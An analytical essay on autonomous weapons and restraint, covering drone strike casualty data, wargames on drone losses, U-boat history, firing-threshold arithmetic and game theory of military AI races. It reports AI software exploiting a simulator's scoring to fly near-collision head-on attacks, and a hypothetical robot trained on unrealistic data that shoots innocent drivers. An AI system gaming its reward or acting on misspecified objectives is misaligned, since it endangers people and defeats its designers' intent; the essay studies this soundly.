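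The United States began loosening its rules before the war with Iran, so neither losses in that war nor Iranian tactics can explain the change. Domestic politics and beliefs about how to win explain it better. Savage describes contempt for restrictive rules as central to Hegseth's political identity, and Hegseth presents overwhelming violence as the way to win. McChrystal and the other generals in Afghanistan had tightened their rules while American deaths were rising, because they believed that killing civilians would lose the war. Hegseth, who also served in Afghanistan, drew nearly the opposite lesson.

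These are only a few cases, and leaders do not always reveal their real motives, but their beliefs about what wins wars seem to matter more than the number of soldiers an army has lost. Elections help decide whose beliefs become policy. Putting a machine at the checkpoint would address Hegseth's complaint that strict rules endangered his platoon, but a leader who thinks hesitation loses wars would still have a reason to loosen them.

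## Were strikes more careful when no crew was at risk?

Remotely piloted drones carry no crew, but a person still decides when to fire, so they offer a partial test of whether removing danger makes armed forces more careful. In Afghanistan, for at least one year, drone strikes harmed civilians much more often than strikes by crewed aircraft. If Arkin is right that expendable machines can risk waiting before they fire, drone strikes should have harmed civilians less often.

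### Drone strikes in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which works closely with the US military, studied a year of air strikes in Afghanistan, beginning in mid-2010. The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (Ackerman, 2013) reported that he used classified data on the strikes and the civilian casualties they caused. It quoted the study's unclassified summary, which described drone strikes as "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement". President Obama had said in May 2013 that conventional air power was far less precise than drones.

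Lewis found that an engagement by a drone was ten times as likely to harm civilians as one by a crewed aircraft. Lewis defines an engagement as any use of force against a target, in an explanation that appears in *Playing a blinder*, a post on the war blog Geographical Imaginations. When civilians were harmed, the average number of casualties was about the same for both. Ackerman's opening line misstated the finding by saying that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties.

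Lewis said his finding did not mean that drones had harmed more civilians overall. Drones and crewed aircraft carried out very different numbers of attacks. Suppose crewed aircraft attack 2,000 times and harm civilians in 1 percent of cases, while drones attack 100 times and harm civilians in 10 percent. Drones are ten times as likely to harm civilians in each attack but cause only 10 of the 30 harmful incidents.

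Lewis also warned that the ratio was specific to Afghanistan at that time. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) points out that the study period followed McChrystal's limits on air strikes and coincided with a sharp increase in drone strikes. The full study is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether drones and jets attacked similar targets in similar places.

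The comparison has another weakness as a test of the safety margin. The Taliban had few weapons that could hit a jet at high altitude, so the jet pilots were usually in little danger. Lewis was in effect comparing crews at no risk with crews at slight risk, and this small difference in risk is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. His study is good evidence that removing the crew from the aircraft does not guarantee careful strikes, but it does not show that safety made the drone crews careless.

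Lewis's own explanation is about how crews and analysts choose targets. In a later report on Pakistan, he suggested that misidentification probably caused most incidents that harmed civilians. For example, troops had mistaken men digging drainage ditches for militants burying a bomb, or assumed that everyone near a firefight was taking part. He argued that reducing civilian casualties depends less on the choice of aircraft than on a process that takes such risks into account.

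An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows that long observation can still lead to a mistake. A Predator drone, whose crew was in no danger, tracked three vehicles while people in several places watched its video and interpreted it differently. Before anyone could carry out a proposal to stop the vehicles with helicopters and find out what they were doing, two attack helicopters fired missiles at them, killing between 15 and 21 civilians. A tally by type of aircraft would presumably count this as a crewed attack because helicopters fired the missiles, even though a drone helped bring it about.

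### The fear of losing a target

A drone crew that cannot die may still worry that a suspect will get away. The threshold formula for the checkpoint omitted this concern because the car was coming to the robot. Let V be the value of stopping a hostile suspect, and r the chance that he escapes for good if the crew waits. The firing threshold becomes

C / (C + qL + rV)

For a cheap drone that nobody is attacking, qL is close to zero. Suppose the crew believe that a suspected bomb-maker would go on to kill four people (V = 4), and that they have a 50 percent chance of losing him if they wait. With C at 1, their threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33, the same as for the four frightened soldiers. If the drone can follow him all day with only a 2 percent chance of losing him, the threshold rises to 0.93. A drone's ability to stay in the air therefore encourages its crew to wait only if they expect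 another chance to strike.

Remote crews also still have some of the human weaknesses that Heller hoped machines would avoid. Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, notes that drone pilots suffer from the stress of watching targets for long hours and from the effects of killing.

Figures from Pakistan support Lewis's emphasis on process. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled reports of CIA drone strikes there, counted more than three civilian deaths per strike under President George W. Bush and fewer than one under Obama. It confirmed no civilian deaths in 2013 or 2014. The drones had no crew aboard in either period, so other changes, such as different targets, better intelligence or stricter rules, must explain the fall. The figures are uncertain because reporters could not easily check what happened in the tribal areas. Lewis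 also noted that the US government's counts were lower than nearly every other estimate.

The same drone crew could also face a much stricter standard in one country than in another, even though it was equally safe in both. Guidelines Obama announced in 2013 required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, but they did not apply in "areas of active hostilities". Afghanistan was still such an area in 2015, and Iraq and Syria were also exempt.

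Low risk to crews may also lead to more strikes. Ann Rogers, who has written a book on drone warfare, argues that drones contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza in 2014 because they let Israel watch more potential targets for longer, and because armed forces are more willing to use weapons that don't endanger their own people. For example, an army that halves the risk to civilians in each strike but attacks three times as often will harm 50 percent more civilians.

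### Why the loss of a drone rarely starts a war

A commander whose drone has just been shot down faces a different decision from a crew watching a suspect. Force can no longer save the aircraft, so the commander must decide whether to punish the attacker or deter another attack. In this case, having no crew on board does seem to encourage restraint.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an expensive American drone. Relations between the two countries had been deteriorating since President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident might have started a wider war if the aircraft had carried a crew.

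The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes a similar contrast between two incidents in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly the second time partly because it had lost patience.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave military planners the same crisis with different aircraft to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. He ran the games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned 28 players, all with military experience, to seven teams. Each team played a US planning staff that had 30 minutes to recommend a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over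 a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard were dead.

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only one time in 35.

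The discussions help explain the difference. One drone team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and one of its players suggested sending Katunia a bill. An officer whose team had lost people said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that had lost crews tried to limit the damage. One argued over whether to destroy a company of missile launchers or do nothing for the moment, then settled on striking a single launcher.

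The drone teams also took the loss seriously. They worried that Katunia would shoot down more aircraft if the United States did nothing, and their plans included diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and a show of force. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots back in danger. Another player thought that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a raid or an air strike. The L of a drone that carries secrets can therefore be much higher than its price. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones.

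In these games, the loss of a crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so the games could not show whether the deaths or merely the presence of people mattered. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident, varying whether the pilot was killed, rescued or captured. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they favoured stronger action after the loss of a crewed aircraft than after the loss of a drone, even if the pilot survived.

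Neither the wargames nor the 2019 incident tests whether a machine would hold its fire. The aircraft in the games were unarmed and already destroyed when the players began to deliberate. A navy might decline to bomb a country over a lost drone but still arm its drones to shoot at attackers. The games do support one assumption behind the safety margin, that officers care much less about losing a machine than about losing a crew.

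### How software learned to play chicken

Software that has no life to lose can also be more aggressive than a person. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets against each other at close range. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that Heron's software then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none.

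The software flew straight at its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it sometimes came within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. In training, American pilots normally may not attack each other head-on or come within 500 feet. The rule prevents accidents, but getting that close is also dangerous in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy aircraft may fly into the debris.

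Heron's software learned this tactic in training; nobody programmed it. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the software's reward during training depended mainly on how directly it pointed at its target and how far away the target was. Versions of the software fought each other in a league for the equivalent of 31 years of flying, and Heron kept the winners. Darcey thinks that as the versions all became good at conventional manoeuvres, they could rarely get behind each other, so fights often ended in draws. Versions that opened with a head-on shot won more often.

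The simulator made such shots attractive. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, explain how it kept score. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

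(3,000 − d) / 2,500

This gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so an aircraft gained much more by flying closer. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision, and there was presumably no debris to avoid, since the simulator awarded damage for position instead of modelling bullets.

The software also had its opponent's exact position at every moment, with no sensor errors. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,400 feet per second cross the firing zone in less than two seconds. A person would find it very hard to aim in that time, but software with perfect information could do it repeatedly.

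The Center for Public Integrity attributes the tactic to the software's lack of a self-preservation instinct, which is only part of the explanation. Banger was wearing a virtual-reality headset and could not die either, yet he used tactics like those F-16 pilots learn. Lockheed Martin's software also attacked head-on, although its designers had penalised it for letting an opponent aim at it. It therefore had a kind of self-preservation, but only against the dangers its designers had included. It was penalised for flying too low, which would have lost it the fight. One of its three component programs was also penalised for getting too close, but only when it was chasing an opponent from behind and might overshoot.

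The result may not carry over to real combat. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, warned that the winning software might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). DeMay and colleagues, who built the simulator, also acknowledge that its perfect information was unrealistic.

DARPA's later flights show that designers can add the missing caution. In September 2023, software flew a real jet against an F-16 with a human pilot, so a collision would now have endangered a person. Engineers had written safety algorithms to prevent one, sometimes revising the flight software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). DARPA says the software broke none of the training rules that keep pilots safe, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

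Fear also restrains soldiers, which the checkpoint example leaves out. Salinas, a US Army officer who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, points out that human units often stop attacking or withdraw long before they have lost the ability to fight. He expects autonomous weapons to keep attacking despite their losses until their programming stops them. He offers no tests of such weapons, and a machine could follow an order to hold back just as persistently. But if he is right, a weapon without fear has one less reason to retreat as well as one less reason to shoot too soon.

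### What makes an expendable machine cautious

Losing an expendable machine matters little, so it can take risks, and its orders or training determine their purpose. A robot at the checkpoint can risk destruction to get a better look at a driver, whereas Heron's software took risks to get a better shot. Every opponent in the simulator was hostile, so the probability p that a target was hostile was always 1. A mistaken killing was therefore impossible, and there was no reason to wait for more evidence.

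Having no crew at risk is most likely to lead to caution when waiting reveals something useful, the target will not escape in the meantime, nobody nearby depends on the machine for protection, and whoever sets the machine's goals counts a mistaken killing as a serious loss. The people watching video from the drone over Uruzgan had plenty of time but still misunderstood what they saw.

Suppose engineers train the checkpoint robot in a simulator, giving it one point for every bomber it stops and deducting c points for every innocent driver it shoots. Assume that any bomber it does not shoot gets through. The robot then scores best by firing whenever the probability that a car is hostile exceeds c / (1 + c). With no penalty, it scores best by firing at every car. A penalty of one point gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 40 points raises it to the 0.98 calculated earlier for a robot that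 is worth little.

Even that penalty would not help much if the simulated drivers were unrealistic. If every innocent driver in the simulator brakes at the first warning, the robot will learn to classify anyone who keeps coming as a bomber. It could then put the probability that a driver with failed brakes is hostile at nearly 100%, and shoot.

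## Would opponents exploit a machine that waits?

Opponents can test the checkpoint robot to find out how long it waits. If a car that ignores every warning gets within ten metres before the robot does anything, the next driver knows how close he could bring a bomb. Testing soldiers this way is dangerous because they might shoot the driver while he is still far off. A robot that fires only at 98 percent confidence is much safer to test, and the test driver could be a civilian who doesn't know the purpose of the trip.

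### What delay offers an attacker

An attacker's simplest method is to look like a civilian. If he drives a family car at a normal speed, the robot's estimate of the probability that he is hostile stays below its threshold for firing until he is close enough to destroy it or has already gone past. People do this to human soldiers too. Taliban fighters, for example, fired and then dropped their weapons to look like civilians.

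The law of war prohibits some of these tricks as perfidy. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, intending to betray that confidence. Pretending to surrender is a standard example. But Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, so a trick that destroys only an empty machine may not break the rule. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) points out that the concept also relies on "belief", "confidence" and "trust". It is debatable whether software has any of these.

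Attackers could also steal the robot. A few unarmed people could load it onto a trailer while it waited for proof that they were hostile. They would gain a weapon and perhaps its software, which might show them how it recognises targets.

Blocking the robot gains attackers less, but is even harder to answer with force because it need not look like an attack. If a lorry breaks down in front of the robot's camera, or a crowd gathers around it, attackers may be able to use the road for an hour.

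Attackers could use false signals to make the robot wait when it should fire, for example by fitting a car bomb with an ambulance's lights and markings. Hackers could also change its instructions. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that someone who hijacks a remotely piloted vehicle has to replicate its controls, whereas someone who hijacks a more autonomous one only has to change its general orders.

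Signals can also trick a machine into firing too soon. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, the legal scholar Nathan Leys imagines Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school to draw an attack from a Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. If Hamas had fired rockets from the school, Israel could claim self-defense, but if only a radar was there, Israel would have fired first.

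In this hypothetical case, the trick exploits a machine's readiness to fire rather than its tendency to wait. An owner who lowers the robot's threshold for firing to prevent theft therefore makes this trick easier.

### Seized drones at sea

China and Iran have both seized American sea drones. These were an extreme case of machines that wait, because they were unarmed and could not fire no matter what their captors did.

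The Chinese seizure of December 2016 took place about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A small boat from a Chinese navy vessel took the underwater drone while its survey ship, the Bowditch, was trying to recover it and another, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The American sailors looked on, according to press reports quoted in *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017). China kept the drone for four days, and the Pentagon called the seizure unlawful in DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

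On the night of 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship in the Persian Gulf began towing a Saildrone Explorer, a sailing drone that carries cameras and other sensors. The Iran Primer calls this a brief seizure, while the U.S. Navy (2022) describes it as an unsuccessful attempt. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers responded, each launching a helicopter, and Iran returned the drones after 18 hours.

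Nadimi (2022) reports in *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* that the returned drones were missing their cameras and satellite equipment. The US Navy said that all the technology in them was commercially available and not sensitive, so Iran probably learned little. But the Navy had sent two crewed warships into a confrontation to recover two uncrewed boats, and sending people to rescue a machine reduces the safety gained by not crewing it.

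Iran may also try to block foreign crewless vessels. Its armed forces' chief of staff warned that Iranian ships had orders not to "tolerate" any in their path, and Nadimi thinks Iran could invoke the law of the sea to stop them. He urges American leaders to work out how to protect the vessels, and notes that defending them more forcefully could endanger human lives.

These incidents show that some governments will take a machine that cannot resist, but not how often this happens. The two drones in the Red Sea had operated in the area for more than 200 consecutive days without incident. All the seizures took place in peacetime, when China and Iran had reason to avoid a fight, and both returned the drones, though some equipment was missing. In a war they might keep the drones or sink them.

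### Why submarines stopped giving warnings

German submarines in the First World War faced a similar problem, but with crews aboard. Gay (2026) explains in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* that a warship had to order an unarmed merchant ship to stop for a search, and could sink it only after making sure the crew was safe. A large warship could do this without much danger, but a submarine depended on staying hidden, so surfacing exposed it to gunfire and ramming.

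Britain exploited this weakness. It armed merchant ships, which could often outshoot an early submarine, and flew neutral flags on British ships, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. It also used armed decoys, later known as Q-ships. In November 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, asked for a small steamer with two hidden guns to trap a submarine off the French port of Le Havre.

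*Q-Ships of the Great War* (Coder, 2000) describes how the decoys worked. The navy chose ships that looked too small to be worth a torpedo, so that a submarine would surface and use its deck gun. Some of the crew then staged a panic while the gunners hid. When the submarine came close enough, someone pulled a lever to collapse the false deck fittings, and the gunners opened fire. About 200 vessels served as Q-ships between 1915 and 1917, and they sank fewer than 14 submarines.

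Germany announced on 4 February 1915 that its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships around Britain without warning. The decoys were probably not a major cause, because they had no successes until that summer. 1914-1918-online presents the decision as a response to British countermeasures in general, and says Germany used the British naval blockade as a justification. In a memoir that Gay reprints, Karl Helfferich, then Germany's treasury secretary, gives the blockade more weight, calling the campaign a reprisal for Britain's attempt to starve Germany.

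A failed deal later that month suggests both motives mattered. The United States proposed that submarines go back to stopping and searching merchant ships. In return, merchant ships would stop flying neutral flags, and Britain would let food through to German civilians. Germany accepted this as a basis for agreement but also wanted raw materials. Britain refused.

In January 1916 the US secretary of state, Robert Lansing, proposed that merchant ships carry no guns, so that submarines could warn them more safely. Britain rejected that too. Meanwhile Germany decided to sink armed merchant ships without warning, because it had obtained British instructions telling such ships to attack submarines where possible. Helfferich doubted that a captain could reliably spot a gun through a periscope. In March a submarine torpedoed the Sussex, an unarmed passenger steamer, killing about 80 people by Helfferich's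 count. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the ship for a minelayer.

The United States then threatened war, and on 24 April Germany ordered its navy to follow the old rules again. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law* recounts that the fleet's commander, Reinhard Scheer, was so disgusted that he recalled his submarines from attacking trade. He did not think they were worth using under those rules.

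Germany abandoned its restraint for good in February 1917. According to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, the argument for doing so centred on the naval staff's calculation that sinking about 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Supporters also wanted revenge for the blockade and feared that Germany could not survive another winter of war. Herwig does not list decoys among their motives.

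Historians disagree about how much harm the decoys did. Coder reports that some think they did more harm than good, because Germany used them as an excuse for fiercer attacks. She also notes that the decoys taught many captains to fire torpedoes from under water instead of surfacing, although this used up their limited supply and sent them home sooner. The decoys may therefore have changed how captains behaved without determining Berlin's orders.

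A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why the decoys alone were a weak reason to abandon warnings. Suppose one merchant ship in a hundred is a decoy, and a decoy sinks the submarine and its crew of 30 half the time. An average of 0.15 German sailors then die each time a submarine surfaces to give a warning. If a torpedo fired without warning kills ten merchant sailors, a captain would have to value his own crew's lives about 67 times as highly as theirs to prefer firing without warning. The calculation leaves out armed merchant ships, which were far more common than decoys.

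The treatment of fishing crews also suggests that decoys did not automatically end restraint. *Victim or Participant?* (Gibson, 1991) finds no evidence in British records of German attacks meant to kill or injure fishermen during the First World War. Submarine crews usually boarded the boats and sank them with explosives. Off North America in 1918, they sank 35 fishing vessels and let every crew leave first, but attacked merchant ships without warning. Gibson attributes the difference to the guns that most merchant ships carried. Yet even after Britain hid armed decoys among its North Sea fishing boats in 1915, German crews generally spared fishermen.

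That restraint weakened in the Second World War. In February 1940 the German submarine command took measures against fishing boats with suspicious lights because it thought the boats might be luring submarines into traps. But aircraft had also made it much more dangerous for submarines to stay on the surface, so suspicion of decoys again only partly explains the change.

After that war, the Nuremberg tribunal considered how far an enemy's tactics could excuse such attacks. Britain had told its merchant ships to report submarines and ram them if possible. The tribunal declined to find Admiral Karl Dönitz guilty over his submarines' attacks on armed British merchant ships, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN, a history website. But it did not accept that danger excused everything. It allowed that aircraft might have made rescue impossible, but under a 1936 agreement, a captain who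 could not rescue a merchant ship's crew had to let the ship pass. A similar rule for the checkpoint robot would require it to let through any car it could not check safely.

### The firing threshold after exploitation

The robot's firing threshold, derived earlier as C / (C + qL), was 0.98 when L, the cost of losing it, was 0.05 and q, the chance of losing it by waiting, was 0.5. Exploitation can raise both L and q. Suppose the robot now guards something valuable or holds secrets, so L is 0.5, and attackers have become so skilled that waiting loses it nine times out of ten. With C still at 1, the threshold is

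1 / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.69

The owner values civilians as much as before, but the robot now shoots at a car that is 70 percent likely to be hostile. Previously, it would have let the car come closer.

| Situation | L | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Attackers usually succeed | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Robot guards something or holds secrets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
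| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Four soldiers facing the same attackers | 4 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

Most of the fall comes from the robot's greater value, since a cheap robot's threshold hardly depends on how often attackers succeed. A swarm that can lose a few drones and keep working has little reason to shoot sooner, which is partly why Leys thinks swarms should often absorb the first blow. Exploitation narrows the safety margin here but does not eliminate it, because even the valuable robot should be more patient than soldiers in the same position.

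Losses of even cheap robots can add up, though. If one successful theft encourages nine more, the owner stands to lose ten robots instead of one, and L rises from 0.05 to 0.5. This argument for shooting sooner works only if shooting would deter the later thieves. It also leaves out ways to protect the robot without shooting, such as backing away.

Exploitation may also raise the share of attackers at the checkpoint. When one person in a hundred was armed, someone flagged by the 95 percent accurate detector had a 16 percent chance of being armed. If news that the robot waits attracts enough attackers that one person in nine is armed, that chance rises to 70 percent. A robot with a threshold of 0.69 would then shoot on the detector's alarm alone, and three in ten of the people it shot would be unarmed.

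Better disguises would have the opposite effect, because the detector would miss more attackers and the robot would have less evidence against each one. The robot might then let most attackers through while still shooting innocent people who looked suspicious. Lowering the threshold further would stop more attackers, but the robot would also kill more and more civilians.

### A game between two armies

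An opponent may have robots too. Suppose two armies each decide whether to build restraint into their machines, and each gets points based on how well the war goes for it. The table shows one army's points, and the other army faces the same choice.

| | Opponent restrained | Opponent unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 3 | 0 |
| Unrestrained | 4 | 1 |

Dropping restraint raises the army's score from 3 to 4 if the opponent is restrained, and from 0 to 1 if the opponent is not. Since the army gains a point either way, it drops restraint. The other army reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

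The payoffs so far leave out harm to civilians. Suppose an army that drops restraint also loses 1.5 points for the civilians it harms. It then scores 2.5 against a restrained opponent and −0.5 against an unrestrained one. A restrained army scores 3 and 0, so restraint is now better in both cases. Restraint becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 1 point.

An army fighting insurgents may well face a cost above 1, since harming civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq led to more attacks and fewer tips. The insurgents may not face the same cost, so they may exploit the army's restraint indefinitely. In this version of the game, the army then scores 0, which is poor but better than −0.5, so exploitation hurts it without giving it a reason to change.

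Between two equal armies, civilians' goodwill does less to decide who wins, so losing it might take only 0.5 from an army's score. Each army would then score half a point more by dropping restraint, whatever the other did. If both dropped it, each would finish with 0.5.

Equal armies might still preserve restraint if they meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Suppose each army in the first table stays restrained until the other cheats, then never trusts it again. An army that cheats gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in every later round. Cheating has no net benefit if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

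That result assumes an army notices at once that its opponent has cheated. A firing threshold is a number in software, so a change to it is easier to hide than a missile, and a few extra shootings could look like accidents. If it takes five rounds to detect the change, the chance that each round is followed by another must be at least 80 percent to deter cheating. The threat of later punishment may not be enough near the end of a war, or when one army expects a quick victory.

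The assumption that dropping restraint always gains a point may also be wrong. An unrestrained robot may waste ammunition on harmless cars, shoot soldiers on its own side or fall for a trick like the radar on the school. If these mistakes hurt an army more than firing sooner helps it, the army has a military reason to keep its robots restrained even if it cares nothing for civilians.

### Is military AI a race?

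Researchers have used similar games to study competition over AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle such dilemmas, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. If both countries accept limits, they keep rough military parity, but each would do best by accelerating while the other holds back. In a published example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma by design, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show that real governments face it.

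*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this mathematically, defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each scores 0. If one slows down to make its systems safer and reaches only 8, it scores −2 and its rival scores 2. So both keep racing and reduce safety to the minimum, although each would also score 0 if both stopped at 8.

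The formula contains no penalty for an accident, which makes the result almost inevitable. The paper's reason for leaving it out is that the danger from a stronger rival is immediate, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. Some governments may think this way, but one that expects a serious cost from unsafe machines would calculate differently, as an army does in the two-player game when the cost exceeds 1.

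*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several other models that include the danger. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) show how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance when both would suffer from a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models secrecy, assuming that others see a firm's capabilities only after a delay.

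These papers are about companies developing advanced AI, and the comparison with weapons is imperfect. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share the danger they create, which restrains them. When a checkpoint robot shoots a family by mistake, the army that built it may lose very little, especially if the family lives in enemy territory, so the danger would do little to restrain the army.

The models also describe trading safety for faster development, which is different from making a robot shoot sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that competition over autonomous weapons creates pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight. An army in a hurry might keep a strict 95 percent threshold but deploy the robot before checking whether its estimates were accurate.

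Sceptics question whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because it could provoke a war between great powers and threaten even the winner's survival. It also suggests that arms races between states are often trust dilemmas, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but race because each fears the other will.

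The two-player game becomes a trust dilemma if an army that drops restraint alone scores 2.5 instead of 4 and the other scores stay the same. Each army then does best by matching its opponent's choice. Restraint is the better choice if an army thinks its opponent is more than two-thirds likely to be restrained too. Reassurance could preserve restraint in this game, whereas in the original game an army would drop restraint even if it trusted its opponent completely.

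These arguments apply less clearly to weapons that shoot sooner. Superintelligence might threaten the country that built it, whereas a robot with a low firing threshold mainly threatens the people in front of it. *The Manhattan Trap* is itself pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. It adds that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that would reveal its secrets.

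Weapons competition could still resemble a trust dilemma if other countries punish the side that drops restraint first but excuse the side that follows. Germany sought this excuse in 1915, arguing that Britain's blockade justified its own submarine campaign. The United States rejected this argument, and its threats persuaded Germany in 1916 to resume warning ships before attacking them. By January 1917, German leaders expected to defeat Britain before American troops could make a difference, so the threat no longer deterred them.

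## What self-protection have designers added so far?

When an enemy attacks crewless vehicles, designers mostly respond by adding evasion and decoys. Some have added missiles, but an operator seems to decide when to fire them. These cases show that losses push designers towards self-protection, but none yet amounts to autonomous return fire, in which software would decide by itself to shoot at a supposed attacker.

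| First reported | Threat | Addition | Acts against | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Iraqi fighters attacking US Predator drones | Anti-aircraft missile | Crewed aircraft | Operator |
| 2020 | Missiles fired at US Reaper drones | Pod with decoys | Incoming missiles | Software |
| Autumn 2024 | Ukrainian interceptor drones | Sudden turns and dives | Nothing | Software |
| December 2024 | Russian aircraft hunting Ukrainian sea drones | Anti-aircraft missiles | Crewed aircraft | Apparently an operator |
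| December 2025 | Ukrainian aircraft hunting Russian attack drones | Anti-aircraft missile | Crewed aircraft | Probably an operator |
| September 2026 | Ukrainian interceptor drones | Net gun | Interceptor drones | Probably an operator |

Software triggers the manoeuvres and decoys, which don't directly hurt anyone. The missiles, which can kill an aircraft's crew, depend on an operator who needs a working link to the vehicle. Jamming can cut that link.

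### Drones that dodge

By the summer of 2024, Ukrainian crews were bringing down many Russian reconnaissance drones with interceptors, small drones that a pilot steers into the target by video feed. According to *The Battle for the “Small Sky”* (Yan, 2026), these losses crippled Russian artillery and aviation. In autumn 2024, a Russian Zala drone suddenly fell to one side and changed course as an interceptor closed in. This was an early sign of the evasion software described in Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs begin to maneuver away from threats*.

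An interceptor has to broadcast its video to its pilot, so some Russian drones carry a radio detector and turn when it picks up a strong signal nearby. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems* (2025), most Supercam reconnaissance drones now have one fitted at the factory. Other drones have an extra camera and software that recognises an interceptor and chooses a manoeuvre. Much of this information comes from one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises his government and publishes photographs of captured parts.

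A reconnaissance drone can fly for hours, but an interceptor's battery lasts only a few minutes, so the drone may be able to escape by making sharp turns until the battery runs out, even if it can't outrun the interceptor.

Ukrainian designers copied the idea once Russia had interceptors too. By the end of 2025 Rubicon, Russia's leading drone unit, said it had shot down more than 1,300 reconnaissance drones. The Ukrainian company DeViro fitted about a hundred of its Leleka-100 drones with a rear-view camera and software that automatically starts evasive maneuvers. A commander told Yan that before the new system, every flight in his area had ended with the loss of the aircraft, but that the Russians had not shot down any drones equipped with it.

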